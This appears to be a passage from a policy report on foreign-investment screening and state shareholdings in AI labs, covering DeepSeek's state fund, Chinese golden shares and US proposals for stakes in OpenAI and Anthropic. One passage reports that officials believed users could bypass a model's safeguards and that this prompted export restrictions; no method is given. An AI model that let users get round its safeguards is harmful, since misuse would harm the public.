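The rules cover investment from outside the EU, so they do not apply to Luxembourg's purchase of shares in Mistral but would apply to a large purchase by Abu Dhabi's MGX. The EU does not treat ownership by another member state as a security problem, even though France and Luxembourg might one day want different things from the lab.

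### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, is closer in reach to the Chinese law than to the European one. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. If it does not, the deal is void. The government can also examine smaller stakes that bring material influence, usually for up to five years after the deal.

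The mandatory rule covers companies that develop AI to identify or track people, objects or events, or for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. It would not cover a lab that only used a language model to write marketing copy. It probably covers most frontier labs, since their models find software vulnerabilities and recognize objects in images. In 2025 the government consulted on changes to the list of areas, including its description of AI.

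The decided case closest to AI concerned a licence rather than the sale of a company. The University of Manchester wanted to license its designs for SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera sensors that process images on the chip itself, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. Such sensors can help a robot or drone recognize very quickly what it sees. In July 2022 the business secretary prohibited the licence, on the grounds that the technology could be used to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security. It was the first prohibition under the Act. The government could block a licence because the Act covers purchases of assets, including ideas and techniques, as well as shares.

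Britain might also have blocked a sale like that of Manus. Its National Security and Investment Act can apply to a foreign company that carries on activities in Britain or supplies customers there, though filing is mandatory only in the first case. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI lab, in 2014, eight years before the Act came into force. DeepMind kept its base in London and grew much larger with Google's money, but Google has controlled decisions about its work.

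### How the regimes differ

| Rules | What brings a deal under review | What the public learns | What can happen after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, foreign investors | Control in an important sector, or another investment that may affect security | In Manus's case, one sentence without reasons | Parties must restore the earlier position |
| United States, foreign investors | Control, or access and influence in a sensitive business | Mostly yearly totals | Sale or conditions |
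| United States, investors abroad | An American investment in listed Chinese technology | The thresholds, in advance | Fines or a forced sale |
| Britain | More than 25% in 17 areas, or material influence | A notice with brief reasons | Void if unnotified, or a forced sale |
| European Union, from 2027 | Foreign investment in AI and other listed sectors | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

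China's remedy is the most unusual because it required Meta and Manus to go back to the way things were in December 2025. The shares could be returned, but reversing everything else was almost impossible. The remedy did leave the founders in charge of their company. Western governments usually tell an unwelcome owner to sell to someone acceptable. In 2022, for example, Britain ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a Welsh chip factory, which went to an American company. The United States made ByteDance give up most of TikTok's American business in early 2026, but let it keep just under 20%.

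The differences in openness are wider. The TikTok dispute produced a congressional report and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that set out the government's fears about data. LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian owners, went to court over a British order to sell a broadband company and lost in 2024. Manus had no chance to bring its case before a judge. China's rules do allow the parties to consult the office, answer questions and change their plans before a decision. The Chambers analysis infers that some bargaining probably failed before the ban, though the decision does not mention any.

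All of these governments look beyond where a company is registered, and all can act on what an owner might do, as Britain did with Kuwait's shares in BP. They mostly consider who is buying, whereas China in this case also considered where the technology was first developed. Unlike a buyer's shareholders, the Beijing origins of Manus's engineering team cannot be changed. China has not announced how many years abroad, or how much new work, would make such a company foreign. The safest course for a Chinese founder who wants American investors is now to leave before writing any code, because the 2021 measures would be much harder to apply to a company that never had a Chinese office.

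## China's state AI fund in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, took no outside money for nearly three years. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the lab in Hangzhou in July 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer's profits. Its R1 model surprised Silicon Valley in January 2025. According to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round*, rising computing costs and competition for researchers then made it hard for the lab to keep funding itself. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed a first funding round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. A state fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights.

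### The terms of the June round

Most public information about the terms comes from two people who spoke to The Information, an American technology news site. Reuters repeated the story but could not verify it, though company records published in July closely match it.

Outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than buy shares in DeepSeek itself. They have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years. They also do not expect board seats, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). In return, they see private financial information and get priority in later rounds.

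The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the Chinese state set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. It bought its shares directly from the company, with voting rights and no restriction on when it can sell them. The table gives the amounts that EMSNow reports.

| Investor | Paid (yuan) | Votes in DeepSeek | Lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion | Yes | Not reported |
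| Tencent | 10 billion | None | Five years |
| CATL (batteries) | 5 billion | None | Five years |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 billion each | None | Five years |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 billion | Yes | None |

The official register, which DeepSeek updated on 14 July, lists the fund's stake as 0.28% and the partnership's as 8.52%, according to *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026). At a valuation of 330 billion yuan, 1 billion yuan would buy 0.3% of the company. If the fund paid 1 billion yuan for its 0.28%, the whole company was worth about 357 billion.

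The partnership's figures imply nearly the same valuation. Tencent owns about a third of it, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Since Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, the partnership must have raised about 30 billion for its 8.52% stake, which values DeepSeek at about 352 billion yuan. The state fund therefore seems to have paid the same price as the other investors but received better terms.

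Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to trace, because the two new shareholders' holdings account for the whole increase in DeepSeek's registered capital in July, from 15 million to about 16.45 million yuan. Liang may have paid for his shares earlier. In April he put in new capital that raised his direct holding from about 1% to 34%, according to TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*.

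### What 0.28% of the votes can do

Before the round, Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek, directly and through his stakes in other shareholders. The sale of 8.8% to new investors reduced his stake to about 77%. He also controls the partnership's votes, so he could cast at least 85% of the total.

Chinese company law requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds of the votes for major ones, such as changing the company's articles, issuing shares, merging or closing down. Liang could pass any of these alone. The state fund cannot block a decision, choose a director or call a shareholders' meeting, which takes 10% of the votes. Nobody has reported that it has a board seat. A private agreement could give it more power, but on the known terms the holding is an ordinary minority stake.

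Owning shares directly still brings some rights regardless of the stake's size. DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, so any shareholder may read its board resolutions and financial reports. A shareholder may also ask to inspect the accounts, and may sue if the company refuses. If one shareholder wants to sell to an outsider, the others can normally buy the shares first on the same terms. Tencent paid ten times as much as the fund, but it holds its stake indirectly and must rely on its contract for such rights.

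These rights may not last. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. DeepSeek would have to become a joint-stock company first, and the law lets only shareholders with at least 3% of such a company inspect its accounts.

The fund could have some influence because it is free to sell its shares. Its stake in DeepSeek is tiny, but if a state fund sold abruptly, other investors would wonder what Beijing knew. This influence comes from the state's ownership of the fund, so it would be much the same if the shares had no votes.

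There is no sign so far that the fund has used any of these powers. DeepSeek did suspend its second funding round in July, days after the leak of a viral transcript attributed to Liang, in which he reportedly spoke of China's reliance on Nvidia's chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) traces the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over the leak. Officials may have disliked the remarks too, but there are no reports that they intervened, and the round went ahead in the autumn.

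### The Big Fund and the AI fund

On 6 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's funding round at a valuation of about $45 billion. The Big Fund has financed China's chip industry since 2014. Some later articles treated the talks as a finished deal. For example, Lazarus (2026) wrote on 19 May, in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, that DeepSeek's first outside cheque "came from the Chinese government".

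The final terms do not name the Big Fund. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round himself. The state's only direct contribution was the AI fund's 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the money raised.

The AI fund is easy to confuse with the Big Fund, whose third phase provided nearly all of the AI fund's capital when it was registered in January 2025. Talks that began with the Big Fund may therefore have ended with a purchase by the AI fund, or Liang may have declined a larger offer. Neither side has explained what happened. The Big Fund does not control DeepSeek and did not provide most of its financing.

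### More state money, still without votes

The second round raised nearly $16 billion, and its investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after the round, and company records updated in November show that a new partnership holds 17.3% of it, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If the AI fund bought no more shares, the new shares diluted its stake to about 0.23%, which would be worth about 1.4 billion yuan, 40% more than it paid a few months earlier.

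According to Yang's list of the new partners, China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership, a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78%, and China Telecom holds 2.87%. The state controls all four parent companies. Together their shares make up about 23% of the partnership, or 4% of DeepSeek, about 17 times the AI fund's stake. China Mobile alone has an interest of about 1.3% in DeepSeek.

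None of these investors can vote on DeepSeek's affairs. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership, so he decides how the partnership votes. This matters more than it did in June because the second round cut his own economic interest to roughly 63%, below the two thirds needed for major decisions. With both partnerships, he still controls about 88% of the votes.

DeepSeek could insist on such terms because more investors wanted to join than it had room for. People close to the deal told Yang that DeepSeek generally refused to negotiate with investors who asked for concessions, and that it vetted the investors behind the funds. One state investor stayed out because it had a rule against entering such structures.

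That detail suggests a mundane explanation for the AI fund's special treatment. The fund's own rules on public money may have required it to hold its shares directly. In that case, the votes came with the shares, and Beijing may not have specifically sought them. The fund may also have wanted a formal position in the company, and Liang may have been unable to refuse. The known terms fit both explanations.

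### State investors in Moonshot AI and Zhipu

Other Chinese labs have also taken state money. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, raised more than $3.9 billion in the first months of 2026. Its new shareholders include the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). The food delivery company Meituan led the latest round through its investment arm. The sizes of the state holdings and the rights attached to them are not public.

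China Daily, Cheng's state-owned newspaper, presents these purchases as a national strategy. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors also bring computing power, data and industrial contacts. He thought China Mobile might build Kimi into its telecom services, giving Moonshot access to hundreds of millions of users. Regardless of a shareholder's voting power, its vast cloud business is valuable to a lab that cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

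Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, has the most state investors. A fund backed by China's social security reserve invested in 2023, and Beijing's AI fund followed. In 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai agreed to put in a total of about 2.8 billion yuan. Its foreign shareholders included Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that had to leave Rain AI. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth $95 billion by mid-June, according to Jiang.

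The Zhipu case shows that "the state" can mean several separate investors. A city government that buys shares in a lab usually wants an office, jobs and tax revenue, and it competes with other cities for them. Four cities with small stakes in the same company are poorly placed to direct it and may want different things from it. The AI fund answers to the central government, so its investments are a better guide to national policy.

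### Golden shares in internet companies

Beijing has used small stakes to gain control rights before, mostly over what people read and watch. These golden shares are in subsidiaries that run particular services or hold particular licences, though people often describe them as 1% stakes in the technology giants themselves.

In 2020 a state-owned company paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media platform. The state-owned company could appoint one of three directors and veto some content decisions and some future fundraising. In 2021 another state entity bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and filled one of three board seats. A similar purchase in a subsidiary of the e-commerce group Alibaba followed in 2023.

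The AI fund paid the full market price for its 0.28% of DeepSeek, and its known votes are in proportion to its shares, whereas Weibo's state shareholder paid very little for powers far beyond its 1%. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so a veto over an editor's decisions would do little to control what people do with them. The state could still negotiate a golden share later, perhaps as a condition of approving the listing. Prospective investors could check the prospectus for one.

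### Steering labs without seizing them

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize its labs because it can already influence them in many ways, including data rules, cybersecurity reviews and informal instructions. It describes a paradox of control, in which the government can compel a lab to cooperate but cannot compel it to do excellent research, especially if a takeover has driven its researchers away. Leaving labs in private hands is also consistent with official policy, since the Communist Party promises to support both the public and the private economy, and a 2025 law on private business repeats the promise.

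The labs' recent history is good evidence for this argument. China undid Meta's purchase of Manus though it owned no stake in the company, and officials told Moonshot and other firms not to accept American money without permission. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing in 2020, and by 2023 its founder, Jack Ma, had given up control without the state buying him out.

DeepSeek seems to have followed official advice well before the AI fund became a shareholder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's chips after the success of R1. Its engineers could not train a new model on them, went back to Nvidia for training, and lost months. Wang Peng cited DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips as an example of what capital can achieve, but the move began before the lab had any outside capital. The episode also shows that government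 steering can delay a lab's work.

The state's share purchases are evidence on the other side, since it is unclear why it would buy so many if rules and advice were enough. Lazarus cites the data company PitchBook, which found that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The count includes small start-ups and does not distinguish deals by the rights acquired. Much of this investment probably serves industrial policy, which requires money whether or not the state wants control. The golden shares are stronger evidence, because Beijing wanted a director inside Weibo and ByteDance even though it already had sweeping powers over online content.

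China has also taken over private companies that it considered dangerous. In 2018 the insurance regulator seized Anbang, a private insurer with roughly 2 trillion yuan in assets, and a court sent its chairman to prison for fraud. Unlike an insurer, an AI lab depends mainly on its employees, who can resign. But the case shows that Beijing will accept the downsides of a takeover if it thinks the alternative is worse.

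The steering argument therefore describes 2026 well but is less reliable as a forecast. It is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can count any measure short of a seizure as steering, including the purchase of shares. A serious dispute would be a clearer test, for example if a lab insisted on publishing a model that officials thought too dangerous to release. DeepSeek could plausibly be that lab, because Liang has promised investors that he will keep developing open-source models.

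### How Washington reads state capital

The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. American companies need a licence to export to listed firms, and the Commerce Department normally refuses. The department said it listed Zhipu because the company's AI research helped modernize China's military. It did not cite Zhipu's state shareholders. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

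Most of the city investments came after the listing, so they cannot have prompted it. The listing may have encouraged those investments, since a company cut off from American suppliers is an obvious candidate for public support. In June 2025 OpenAI, a competitor of Zhipu, wrote that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion from state-backed investors and was trying to make Chinese systems the standard in developing countries.

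In 2025 an American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and others. The Commerce Department and the rest of the government held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarized in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). News of the delay came out around 17 June 2026, about a day after the first reports that a Chinese state fund had bought voting shares in the lab.

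Trade diplomacy seems to have mattered more than the state fund's purchase in whether the United States added DeepSeek to its Entity List. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry, Lin Jian, responded by urging the United States to stop politicizing trade and technology. In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, but not DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips and did not say that any diversion had occurred. Under that standard, officials could cite DeepSeek's state shareholder as evidence against it if the politics changed.

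The US government has treated state ownership as disqualifying in other industries. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission refused to let China Mobile offer international phone service in the United States, because the Chinese government owned the company and could direct it. In April 2025 the House committee on China complained that DeepSeek's systems were connected to China Mobile's. China Mobile has since invested in DeepSeek, and its stake is several times larger than the AI fund's.

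The private investors will not reassure Washington either. In January 2025 the Pentagon put both Tencent and CATL on its list of Chinese military companies, a label both rejected. Many American officials also point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges every organization in the country to assist the intelligence services. Officials who read the law that way consider a Chinese lab to be at the state's disposal whether the state owns 0.28% of it or none, so selling the AI fund's shares would not change their minds.

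## Proposals for the United States to own shares in its AI labs

China's AI fund seems to have paid the same price for its shares in DeepSeek as private investors did. Most proposals in Washington would instead give the government shares in American labs without payment, as a gift or a tax. None seems to have led to a deal by early December 2026, so the best guide to how the United States behaves as a shareholder is its stake in the chipmaker Intel.

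### How Intel's subsidies became shares

Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, and was due to receive the money as its projects advanced. On 22 August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $5.7 billion of the grants early, along with $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the armed forces. In return Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price, and the stake came to 9.9%.

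The government spent nothing beyond what it had already promised, but it gave up most of the conditions on its grants. The department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the grants as discharged, as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. Intel (2025) reported that the two sides amended the funding agreement five days later to carry out the deal.

The department's Intel shares carry votes, though some press reports call them non-voting. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board opposes. It can vote as it likes only in a few cases, such as on a proposal that would breach the deal or badly damage Intel's relationship with the government. On most questions, then, the stake strengthens Intel's management, and Intel warned its other shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

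The government has more influence over whether Intel sells its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. The higher Intel's share price, the more such a foundry sale would cost its other shareholders. Unlike a golden share, this arrangement doesn't let the government veto the sale.

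The Intel deal's legal basis is open to challenge. Congress wrote the CHIPS Act to subsidize factories, and Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might decide that the deal was unauthorized and void. Intel also warned of possible trouble abroad, where it made 76% of its sales.

By early July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, during a rally in most chip companies' shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The government's $8.9 billion investment was then worth about $44 billion on paper, including shares it had not yet received.

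The administration has since bought into many other companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in industries such as energy, defence and critical minerals. Stakes in the labs would be the first that the federal government had taken in an industry's most dominant firms, according to American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*.

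### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to CNBC reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on economic policy that proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In the passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

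On 2 June Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would take half of each large AI company. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Vice President JD Vance said Trump would rather give people a stake than cash, according to Tom's Hardware.

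At the start of July, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's 5% offer. Altman wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The newspaper's sources described the talks as conceptual, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

| Proposal | Share of each company | Source of the shares | Who would hold them |
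|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | Left open | Left open | A public wealth fund |
| Trump's remarks, June 2026 | No figure | "Partnerships" with the labs | Undecided |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% | A tax paid in new shares | A seven-member federal commission |
| OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5% | Gifts from the labs | A fund modelled on Alaska's |

None of the other companies that Altman wanted to include has publicly agreed, and it is unclear which of them the administration has approached. Trump spoke of discussing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but in early July PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about sharing profits. Anthropic has supported the general idea of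 a public fund, and Sanders quotes the company in his bill, along with OpenAI and Elon Musk.

Anthropic listed its shares in November without any reported government stake. There is no public sign that the administration and OpenAI reached an agreement or formally ended their talks. A Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the Sanders bill, according to Roll Call (2026), and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trump's separate plan for a national sovereign wealth fund, which he first raised in February 2025, had made little progress by summer 2026.

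The law is one reason for the delay. The Commerce Department could take shares in Intel by converting grants it had awarded the company, but the labs have no comparable grants. Congress would probably have to create a fund, choose an agency to receive the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds, so even a gift of shares could need legislation.

### Inside the Sanders bill

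The text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office covers much more than the labs. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, the chips and computers used for large-scale AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A chip designer such as Nvidia would clearly qualify. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to move its AI work into a separate company that had no other business and was not owned by a company that did.

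Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with a million shares would issue another million, and each existing owner's percentage would halve. Although called "one-time", the tax would also apply to shares issued later, including those paid to employees.

The bill would make it much more expensive for a lab to raise money. The investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round got about 6.7% of the company. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had to issue the same number of shares to the Treasury for nothing. At the same valuation, the round would have diluted existing shareholders by about 13.5% instead of 6.7%.

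A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years after leaving. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

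The commission would use its votes to elect as many directors as it could to each company's board. These directors would work for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the companies' solvency, even when that reduced profits. The bill would protect them from lawsuits by shareholders who objected. Senator Bernie Sanders's office said in its announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

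If the bill passed, companies would probably challenge it in court as a seizure of property without compensation. The commission's independence would also be uncertain, since Trump has fired members of other commissions who had similar legal protections.

### What 5% and 50% would be worth

At the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value each year, the rate in the Sanders bill, would give each person about $6 a year. The same share of Anthropic would have been worth $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation cited in Nolan (2026), *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Together the two stakes would have been worth about $91 billion, roughly the size of Alaska's Permanent Fund, but Alaska has about 740,000 residents and the United States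 has about 340 million.

Half of OpenAI was worth $426 billion at the March valuation. Sanders's office put the whole fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each. But half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic came to only about $0.9 trillion at these valuations, so the great majority of the $7 trillion must come from chipmakers, cloud computing and other businesses.

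The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, payments should not require the fund to sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share, so if the Treasury received $350 billion on its half, the other shareholders would receive $350 billion too. OpenAI's documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. For some years the fund would have to either sell shares, which would reduce the public's holding, or pay far less than $1,000.

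*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, argues that a 5% fund either depends on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI may do. The arithmetic supports the second point, since OpenAI's offer, at $6 a year, is too small to help anyone who loses a job.

### Votes are separate from money

A government that wanted a say in a lab's decisions could easily accept shares with too few votes. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so someone who bought every other voting share could still be outvoted. A gift of 5% of the company in ordinary shares would carry about 3.5% of those votes, though it would have been worth $75 billion when Anthropic listed.

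Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the founders needed the arrangement because their economic stake alone would have given them only a limited voice once the public could buy shares. They can now give away most of their wealth without losing voting control. According to an October 2026 Fortune article, their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

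OpenAI also separates control from ownership. Its nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the equity, but its power over the board comes from a separate, special share of Class N stock, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) explains. That share also gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", which the company's articles do not define. For a government worried about dangerous models, rights like these would be far more useful than 5% of the ordinary shares. No reports suggest that OpenAI's offer included them.

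Sanders's lawyers seem to have anticipated the problem. Because the Treasury would receive half of every class, Anthropic would apparently have to issue it a second Class F share and half of the class held by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, regardless of Anthropic's charter. The commission would then have half the votes on everything, so it could block any decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

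### Would a shareholder government regulate less?

In late June 2026, OpenAI postponed the full release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Less than a week later, OpenAI's 5% proposal was in the news. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about model releases. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

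The worry that owning shares would make regulators lenient is reasonable, but taxes already give the government a large interest in the labs' profits. Of every $100 in taxable profit, the federal government gets $21 and shareholders get $79. A 5% stake would add about $4, for a total of $25. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would bring the total to about $60. If an interest in profits makes regulators lenient, a 5% stake would add little to the existing problem, whereas a 50% stake would add a great deal.

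However, a stake could influence regulation more than a tax would. The tax applies to every company, so the Treasury loses little if OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money in that case, and its regulators might find reasons to be stricter with Anthropic. Altman's plan to include every leading lab would remove that motive. Share prices are also public and change every day, so a president who had boasted about the government's gains might hesitate to issue a safety order that would erase billions of dollars of them, even if the sum hardly mattered to the federal budget.

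Evidence from other industries is limited. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) cites Volkswagen, among other companies, as an example of public ownership. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of Volkswagen's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Two years later a German newspaper reported that the state's premier, Stephan Weil, had let Volkswagen see a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. Weil replied that the company had only checked it for errors and that his criticism had stayed in. Critics fear this kind of closeness, but the German federal authorities, which owned no Volkswagen shares, had missed the cheating too.

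More recently, in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government had restricted such sales on security grounds and now earns more when it allows them. It might have issued the licences anyway, so the case shows a conflict of interest but does not prove that the money changed its decision.

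Supporters of public stakes have suggested ways to manage the conflict, including non-voting shares, which would keep officials out of a lab's business decisions. But these shares would not reduce the financial motive, because they lose as much value as voting shares when a release is late.

If independent trustees held the shares and officials who license or restrict models had no part in managing them, those officials would have less reason to think about the share price. The Sanders commission is a version of this, and its directors would have instructions to put public safety ahead of profit. That protection depends on the president respecting the commission's independence. People would also expect the fund to pay them $1,000 a year, so their representatives in Congress might press regulators not to endanger it.

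### The Fable 5 restriction

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it ordered the company to keep its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. The order imposed the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for most of June 2026, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

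Officials believed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards but gave no public evidence for this. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was limited and did not justify such a broad measure. According to the Cairo Review, cloud companies, Anthropic, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision between them. It was unclear then and afterwards who had the authority to settle a disagreement about whether a model was safe to release.

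Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted the officials, even though Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic and could have lost a good deal from a restriction in the months before the stock market listing. Amazon therefore seems to have helped bring about a safety measure against its own financial interest. It is an imperfect stand-in for a government, because it also sells access to Anthropic's models and may have feared blame if someone misused them. But the case shows that owning shares does not always stop an investor from raising concerns.

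Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May, or about $3.9 billion a month. If the restriction had cost the company a whole month's revenue, which it surely did not, the share of that loss for a government with a 5% stake would have been less than $200 million. The government could have lost much more through the share price, since a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it almost $5 billion on paper.

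The episode suggests that owning shares in a lab does little to help a government stop or delay a release. Washington used an order to do what an ordinary shareholder could not have done. Owning shares would probably only have given the government a reason to hesitate.

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, but they would not let officials tell Anthropic how much to spend on safety research or which experiments to run on its own computers. A government with a majority on the board could give such instructions without passing a law or defending an order in court. Neither OpenAI's offer nor the stake in Intel would give the government that control.

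### The free-market objection and the case for public equity

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked public stakes in AI labs on the day Trump endorsed them. He called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that government minority stakes and full takeovers are versions of the same mistake, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He thinks markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them, while officials with shares would have to decide which firms and technologies deserve support. He would address concerns about AI with broad taxes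 or rules that apply to everyone.

American Action Forum, another free-market research group, expects the damage to spread to the labs' customers. A business might choose a government-backed AI tool to please the White House, even if a rival's product was better. Labs could also use their ties to the state to argue for regulations that keep new competitors out. In a separate critique of the Sanders bill, American Action Forum notes that the government's directors would sit on the boards of rival companies with identical goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but that seems hard to enforce.

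The common-ownership formula that made MGX's influence look negligible gives a very different result for the Sanders bill. Suppose that the levy cuts the founders' stake in lab A from 10% to 5%, that they and the commission each have half of the influence at A, and that the commission also owns half of lab B. Ignoring other shareholders, κ is about 0.91, so A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit as much as 91 cents of A's own. The formula assumes that the commission wants profit, which the bill does not make its goal, so much would depend on the commission obeying its instructions. If the government instead had 5% of both labs and 3.5% of the influence at A, κ would be only about 0.03. The competition argument is therefore strong against the Sanders bill and fairly weak against OpenAI's offer, as long as every lab takes part.

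Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, see public ownership as a question of democracy, because a few companies are changing work and public debate and the public has almost no say in how. They criticize Trump's deals too, because the administration made them with little public discussion, but they think the remedy is better public ownership. They point out that many European and Asian governments hold stakes in large companies, which can help keep jobs at home.

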